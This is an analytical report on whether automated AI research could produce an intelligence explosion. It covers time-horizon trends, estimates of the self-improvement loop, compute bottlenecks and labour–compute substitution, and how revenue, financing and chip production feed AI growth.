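Tadepalli assumes that a given percentage gain in AI technology always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Other researchers expect the horizon to grow faster than that, because they think longer tasks demand few new skills. Someone who can write a correct line of code has a lot to learn before finishing a day-long project, but someone who can plan, test and repair a project for a year probably needs to learn little more to keep going for two. As Kwa notes, an AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

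Ord's warning about time horizons applies here, because an AI needs only to stop making fatal mistakes for its horizon to become infinite. If an AI has a constant chance f of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, it completes a task of T hours with probability e^(−fT). Its 50% horizon is then about 0.69/f, or 69 hours at a 1% error rate. Going from 1% to 0% may be no harder than the earlier steps, or it may be impossible.

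The measurements don't yet support this view. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date. Doubling times then fell from seven months to three or four, which could have been the start of the predicted acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, suggests that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused a one-off speedup, and predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, so growth had neither slowed as predicted nor clearly sped up further.

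Longer tasks may require skills that shorter ones don't. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a month of research differs from a day mainly because the researcher must choose what is worth doing, longer tasks do demand a new skill. Most months-long human projects also involve other people, whereas METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained. Kwa points out that it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon should be able to do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

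Recent data can't separate these views because their predictions diverge slowly at first. For example, a horizon might start at one working week and take 3.6 months to double the first time. After seven doublings, it would be 128 weeks, or about two and a half working years.

| Each doubling takes | First two doublings | All seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 6.8 months | 19 months |
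| the same time | 7.2 months | 25 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.6 months | 34 months |

After two doublings, the three cases are less than a month apart, while a single horizon estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Yet forecasts depend on which case is right. Kwa reports that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The project's forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), name the disagreement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as one of two major weaknesses of forecasting from horizons. The other is that nobody knows what horizon, if any finite one, would amount to full automation of coding.

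The dispute matters less for Tadepalli's question. Faster-growing horizons would raise the capability return, which is already the higher of the two returns. AI would take over research sooner, but progress would still slow afterwards if efficiency lagged.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow an improvement around one full turn of the loop and multiply together how strongly each step responds to the one before. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

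(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI methods and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. In one turn of the loop, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points of capability. Those points must then double research effort again, which requires each point to make research roughly 15% more productive.

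The best available evidence suggests a gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The threshold required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, so on their numbers the loop was not self-sustaining over that period. They add that the gain per point is probably rising, which an average over the whole period would not show.

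The margin is less secure than it looks. One of the listed estimates is that the efficiency of AI methods grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

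Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with Tadepalli's 49% because they test the loop at its present strength, while Tadepalli asks where it leads in the long run if past trends continue. Their model also multiplies the responses at each step, so a strong response at one step can make up for a weak one elsewhere, whereas in Tadepalli's model the lower return determines the outcome.

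Cunningham and colleagues allow for bottlenecks by letting the responses weaken over time, which can turn an acceleration into a brief spurt. Suppose training needs two procedures that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that procedure's compute use by a factor of 10 reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and cutting it by a factor of 100 reduces the total to 50.5. However much AI improves that procedure, overall efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in speeding up code, and less in designing new kinds of model. They also consider it plausible that AI could improve rapidly at easily checked work, including the easily checked parts of AI research, while improving much more slowly at everything else.

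Two of the paper's authors, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calibration a first draft and say its most uncertain link is how AI research responds to better AI. They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

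## Can AI research speed up if computing power stays fixed?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that AI researchers would need for experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which occupies chips for hours or months. A laboratory that automates its research without buying more chips gets a huge number of new researchers sharing the same chips.

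AI could supply far more researchers than a company's chips could run experiments for. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that one day of a researcher's work takes roughly 500,000. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. A company with 4,000 human researchers would then have 5,000 AI researchers for each of them, and most would be waiting to use the experimental chips that one person uses now.

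Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the dispute as an exchange between a sceptic and an optimist. The sceptic says that progress depends on experiments, so if computing power is fixed, extra researchers soon stop helping. The optimist answers that AI could plan experiments well enough to waste no computing power, keeping progress fast. The sceptic replies that progress would slow again, because ideas get harder to find and each advance needs more experiments than the last.

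### How well can labour replace compute?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and compute instead of between research tasks. Economists usually describe it with the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1. L then rises to 10 while K stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1 + 1/L), so F rises to about 1.8 and would never reach 2 however large L became. At σ = 2, it becomes F = (0.5 + 0.5√L)², so F rises to about 4.3 and has no ceiling as L grows.

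| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a ceiling. For labour and physical capital in the rest of the economy, Forethought gives a range of estimates equivalent to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87, and one well-known estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7. If σ were also 0.7 for AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would multiply research effort by only five.

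The ceiling also depends on γ, which in this example is compute's share of the research budget if a company divides that budget sensibly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts this share at about two thirds for OpenAI. With γ at two thirds, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and from 32 to about 8 at σ = 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into Jones's growth equation and worked out when fully automated research would accelerate with compute fixed:

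- If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the missing compute, and the condition is the familiar one, r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ)r > 1. With γ at two thirds, r would have to exceed 3, which matches the threefold cut in returns that Ho and Whitfill found.
- If σ is below 1, research effort stops rising, and acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. A fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

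These are conditions for acceleration that never stops. A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a long period of acceleration. At σ = 0.83 and equal weights, a millionfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 24.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They inferred it from how the companies divided their money as prices changed. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If chips can easily do the work of people, a company will buy so much more compute that compute takes up a larger share of its budget. If they can't, it will buy only a little more, and compute's share will fall. In the model, a company that minimises its costs follows

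ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

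This method gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their budgets towards it. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, known as frontier runs, since results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. A near-frontier experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of the run. If compute halves in price while frontier runs grow tenfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size costs five times as much. Something like this happened between 2014 and 2024, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as chips got cheaper.

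This reverses the interpretation of the companies' spending. They were now putting a growing share of their money into the input whose price had risen, as a company does when it can't manage without that input. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

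The contrast survived most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu tried.

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

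They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike 2.58. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 300 times its starting level. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies, so they assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%, which would make the ratio nine rather than a third. A different but constant ratio would not affect the slope, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second is more likely to be affected because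 it is supposed to measure the effect of the number of frontier experiments, and a constant ratio means that this number never changed.

The data also give little basis for choosing between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it changed a great deal. However, they calculated research compute by dividing their training compute figures by three, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the second regression. With noisy data, that alone could shift the estimate.

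### Getting more out of each experiment

Many experiments lead nowhere, so choosing them better has the same effect as adding chips. If one experiment in 20 produces an improvement, an AI that doubles the success rate achieves as much as doubling the compute would. AI seems to be getting better at such choices. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's 2025 models made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. How much chip time this saves is unknown. The gain is also limited, since a success rate of one in 20 can't rise more than 20-fold.

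AI researchers could also put more thought into each experiment, by designing it to answer several questions, stopping it once the result is clear and studying the output more closely. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If that guess is right, the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for AI research, because six is above the ceiling of five for σ = 0.7. Manufacturing estimates reflect the effect of adding more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster.

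Fixed computing power would limit research less if small experiments could replace large ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the frontier size can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if no developer could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips.

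That is good evidence that much useful research takes little compute, but a count of innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new network design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale. Barnett also found that among innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled every year. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to learn from small tests does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, so to change those conditions, the ability would have to keep improving as the AI did.

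History gives the optimists some support. Forethought argues that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If research depended strictly on these experiments, progress in methods should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have partly made up for the lost experiments.

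### Do experiments get cheaper as AI improves?

The most important reply is that more efficient methods let a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this a plausible way round the bottleneck. If efficiency increases the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers by the same proportion, research effort also increases by that proportion, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again.

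Chan and colleagues point out in a note that efficiency gains do not remove the compute bottleneck by themselves, because they help experiments and frontier training equally. Suppose a laboratory uses 90 units of compute for experiments and 10 for its main training run, so it can run nine experiments the size of the main run. After efficiency doubles, it can still run only nine at that size, though each now produces a better model.

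The laboratory could turn its efficiency gains into more experiments only by testing its ideas on models no more capable than last year's. That could work well for finding ways to match existing capabilities with less compute. It is less likely to work for finding advances in capability, if these appear only in the most capable models. With fixed compute, an AI workforce might therefore keep growing but have difficulty becoming more capable. The reply also assumes that training and running models become more efficient at similar rates. If training improved more slowly, and σ were below 1, experiments would limit the overall pace of research.

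Forethought makes a more general argument, that researchers would reorganise their work around whatever was plentiful. Estimates of σ for the economy tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to adapt their production methods to a new mix of labour and capital. Fast-thinking AIs might adapt in days or weeks. They could also concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as improving scaffolding. In the extreme case, unlimited AIs could work through a neural network's arithmetic themselves instead of running the experiment. But AI researchers also run on chips, and reasoning through a computation would take far more compute than running it.

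Better use of chips also doesn't help when one experiment has to wait for the result of another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on parallel research as something that slows self-improvement separately from ideas getting harder to find.

Forethought guesses that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, lies between about 0.83 and 1. It bases this largely on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited AI labour would speed up progress at least 10-fold and probably more than 30-fold. The range assumes that labour and compute have equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89, so labour would have to substitute for compute more easily than the bottom of that range implies. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite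 the compute bottleneck, effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### The evidence in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and listed no newer estimate of σ. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the evidence as mixed the same month. On their reading, the available data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. They calculate that if there were no such bottleneck and r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the pace of progress could not double.

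Experiments with random budgets could measure σ directly, but they are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making them cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both would be cheaper still, but their answers would have to be very precise. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and a manager could easily miss that difference. The two cases differ clearly only when labour grows many times over, which a laboratory might be able to test on a small scale with AI labour.

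## Does paying demand for AI's work speed up its growth?

The leading AI companies keep buying more compute. Customers pay for part of it, and investors who expect more customers pay for much of the rest. This money has helped the companies' compute grow about fourfold a year, but it has not yet made the world's stock of AI chips grow at a rising rate.

### From customers to chips

Customers pay for AI to do hard intellectual work mainly because the alternative is hiring an expensive person. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that Anthropic's agents could do an hour-long programming task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At that price difference, buyers switch soon after a model becomes able to do the work. By Todd's count, which excludes Google's Gemini, leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in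 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Much of that apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share did. Anthropic's quarterly growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. Still, growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year.

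Much of this money goes to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), the payments news site PYMNTS puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $50 billion.

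A company can also buy chips before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme while its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors came to lend nearly that much. For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the part without that backing and 5.75% on the largest part with it, though the backed lenders also get repaid first. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with support from Google.

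Companies can borrow against expected demand to buy chips well before that demand arrives. This borrowing also makes the loop between demand and AI's growth fragile, because lenders who begin to doubt future demand can stop construction even while current customers are still paying.

### Davidson's "wakeup"

Tom Davidson's compute-centred model, published in January 2023, was the first full treatment of this loop. In the model, bigger training runs and better methods produce AI that can do more jobs. This AI attracts investment and can do part of the research on software and chips. The investment and the research both increase the effective compute of the next run. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every job would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them.

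In the model, investment grows at its existing rate until a "wakeup time", when everyone realises how valuable AI is. After that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it grows at a rate like that of munitions in wartime, or of the semiconductor industry in its fastest periods. Davidson expected this change because the potential gains were so large. He estimated that AI able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to output, while the world was spending roughly $120 billion a year on hardware research and AI software research combined.

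The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and Davidson ran it many times with values drawn from a range for each. He represented bottlenecks with a parameter equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. In the median scenario, the compute behind the largest AI grows about tenfold a year at first, mostly because of bigger budgets. Around 2040, AI takes over much of the research, which then progresses more in two years than it would in decades at the ordinary pace.

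Davidson guessed that wakeup would come in about 2034, which was far too late. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, almost 1% of world output. Davidson's guess about the early growth in training compute was closer. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, not counting gains from better methods.

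After one large jump, the growth in capital spending since 2023 looks less like Davidson's wartime surge. The largest cloud companies increased their spending by a fairly steady 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found the total on track with an earlier projection. Growth may have sped up somewhat since then. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis in which the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

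### More money, but how many more chips?

Spending speeds up AI's growth only if it buys more chips, and chips have become harder to add. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year on average. Supply could grow that fast because the industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to making AI chips. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew about threefold in 2025 and, in its November 2026 *Data Insights*, 2.6-fold over the latest year. The sources measure capacity differently, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks, but there is no sign of acceleration.

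Some of the extra demand has raised prices instead. The cost of renting a given amount of compute used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by about 30%. A laboratory that doubles its budget can rent 2.9 times as much compute as before after a 30% fall in price, but only 1.5 times as much after a 30% rise. Long contracts protect companies from part of this, but Anthropic had to obtain $5 billion of capacity on short-term terms, which cost significantly more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives this as a main cause of Anthropic's third-quarter loss. Suitable sites for the chips are also scarce. Epoch AI notes that an empty piece of land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment, which is why Anthropic's data centres involve several developers in different power markets.

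The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. Davidson had expected something similar, since his fastest scenarios depended on AI developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips. The gain is one-off, because their share cannot exceed 100%.

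After that, sustaining fourfold growth in compute would mean more than doubling the world's AI capital spending every year, even with chips improving. If that spending started at 1% of today's world output, four doublings would bring it to 16%. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

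In the Reuters analysis, the five companies' capital spending exceeded the $542.9 billion of cash that their businesses generated, for the first time since 2011. Much of that cash comes from customers who are not buying AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes how advertising and retail support the spending, and how AI features in Google's search engine have made search less profitable. But sales at Google's cloud division more than doubled in a year, so demand for computing pays for some of the spending.

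The developers also depend on continued growth. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the next year looks manageable. Epoch AI judged in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, which still seems right. For the later commitments, Anthropic is betting that its revenue will keep multiplying.

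### Do customers crowd out research?

Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. If demand grew fast enough, it could take up so much compute that research slowed, and the revenue route to faster growth would then work against the research route.

This has not happened at Anthropic. The table shows figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), some of them estimates based on the filing.

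| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. In 2025, revenue covered half of the compute bill and investors paid the rest, but in 2026 revenue was nearly twice the bill.

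OpenAI's research and development (R&D) gained compute in 2025 even though its share of the company's total fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D, which includes training, used about half of OpenAI's compute that year and customers used the other half. R&D had the larger share in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Half of the later total is more than twice the whole earlier total, so R&D would have gained compute even if it had previously used all of it.

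These totals are fairly reliable. Epoch AI calculated the 1.74 million from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, and the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports a separate calculation of 1.64 million from OpenAI's cloud bills. The split is less certain because it relies on reported spending.

Paying demand crowds out AI research mostly in the short term. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has, so each chip it gives to research is one that paying customers could have used. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers left about $4.50 after serving costs, partners' fees and marketing. That could pay for far more research compute than the original dollar would have bought, but only later, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand can therefore slow research this year and speed it up the year after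 next. But the $4.50 is an average, so the next customer may pay less, and a chip shortage may raise the price of the compute that the money is meant to buy.

Efficiency gains relieve some of the pressure on compute. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Frontier companies have the most to lose if compute goes to customers instead of experiments, because they must run many experiments to find out what works, while Epoch AI expects companies further behind to learn much of it from them.

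### Better chips and more chips

So far AI has only earned the money for chips, which people have designed and built. AI could also do some of that work, which would make hardware part of the research loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. More and better chips together doubled the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and each was on average about 20% more powerful.

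Forethought's rough estimates for the loops are below. For the odds, Forethought assumes that AI has taken over all the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | many months, to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
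| Chip production | years, to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten, or 14 with all the Sun's energy |

The slowest loops are the most likely to accelerate. In chip technology, each past doubling of research input went with about five doublings of computing per dollar, a much better return than most estimates for software. Forethought still puts the chance of acceleration at only 65%, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories and equipment, and because chips are closer to their physical limits. It expects perhaps a hundredfold improvement from the current kind of chip.

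If robots can build everything that a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. Chip production would then grow exponentially at a steady rate even if the robots didn't improve, and any improvement would raise that rate. Scarce raw materials could make growth slower than exponential, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

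AI will probably take over software research first. An AI company can record its own researchers' work and train on it, whereas much of the knowledge in chipmaking is held by other companies, where experienced workers teach it to new ones, and the experiments need physical equipment. Chip production would also require advanced robots. Forethought therefore describes three possible explosions and estimates the chance of acceleration in each: 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology, and 90% for the "full stack", which also includes chip production. A software explosion could stop after a thousandfold gain, and a slower explosion driven by hardware could follow years later.

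Paying demand matters more for the hardware loops, because new chips and factories need orders, loans and years of investment by other companies.

### When the loops feed one another

In a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, gains in software, hardware and the wider economy feed one another. A simpler calculation than theirs shows why that matters. The amount of AI research labour depends on three things multiplied together: spending on chips, computing per dollar, and the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its labour eventually brings r_s doublings of software efficiency, r_h doublings of computing per dollar, and e doublings of spending. Because the three multiply, their doublings add up, and growth speeds up if

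r_s + r_h + e > 1

With made-up values of 0.4 for software, 0.5 for hardware and 0.2 for spending, each loop would die out on its own, but together they add up to 1.1, so growth would accelerate. An estimate of r below 1 for software therefore rules out only a software intelligence explosion. New chips would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments. A sum above 1 does not show how soon growth would accelerate, and a loop that depends on building new factories takes years to complete a cycle.

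The spending term is the hardest to judge from current figures. Most of the recent rise in spending came from investors putting a larger share of world output into AI, and that share cannot keep doubling for long. Once the share stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy, so e will depend on how much AI adds to output.

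## How does progress from more compute differ from progress from a new paradigm?

With more chips, a developer can run its existing training recipe at a larger scale. A better method, such as a cleaner dataset or a faster training procedure, lets it get the same model from fewer chips. In growth models, these gains are interchangeable, because effective compute doubles whether a developer doubles its chips or halves the compute a model needs. A new paradigm doesn't fit this accounting because it changes what compute can achieve, and it may do things that no amount of compute could have done before.

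A new paradigm could make capability jump without any feedback loop. Even within the current paradigm, compute and methods are hard to tell apart, which affects how far AI research could get on a fixed supply of chips.

### Dividing the credit

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. To estimate how well a model predicts the next word, the formula uses its size, its amount of training data and its release date, which stands in for better methods. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods gave the same improvement as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold.

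Gains from better methods and from more compute multiply, so their shares of the growth in effective compute can be calculated from their logarithms. Methods account for 42% of that growth. Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in the models' errors and attributed only 5–40% of it to methods. They never observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, and they could not separate the effects of better methods from those of better data.

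The 46% software share in Tadepalli's calculation comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where each family's models share the same methods. Within a family, doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. Horizons had grown faster than added compute alone could explain, and the paper attributes the rest to better methods, which implies that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold, which corresponds to Tadepalli's range of 31% to 71% for the software share. Two families are a small sample, and for one of them the paper used horizons estimated from other benchmarks instead of direct tests.

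Other estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, estimates that training compute grows about 5-fold a year and that the gain from methods is 2- to 6-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses 10-fold for methods when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The last row below combines that guess with the 5-fold growth in compute.

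| Source | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 1,000,000-fold in nine years | 22,000-fold in nine years | 42% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5-fold a year | 2- to 6-fold a year | 30–53% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 4.4-fold a year (implied) | 3.5-fold a year | 46% |
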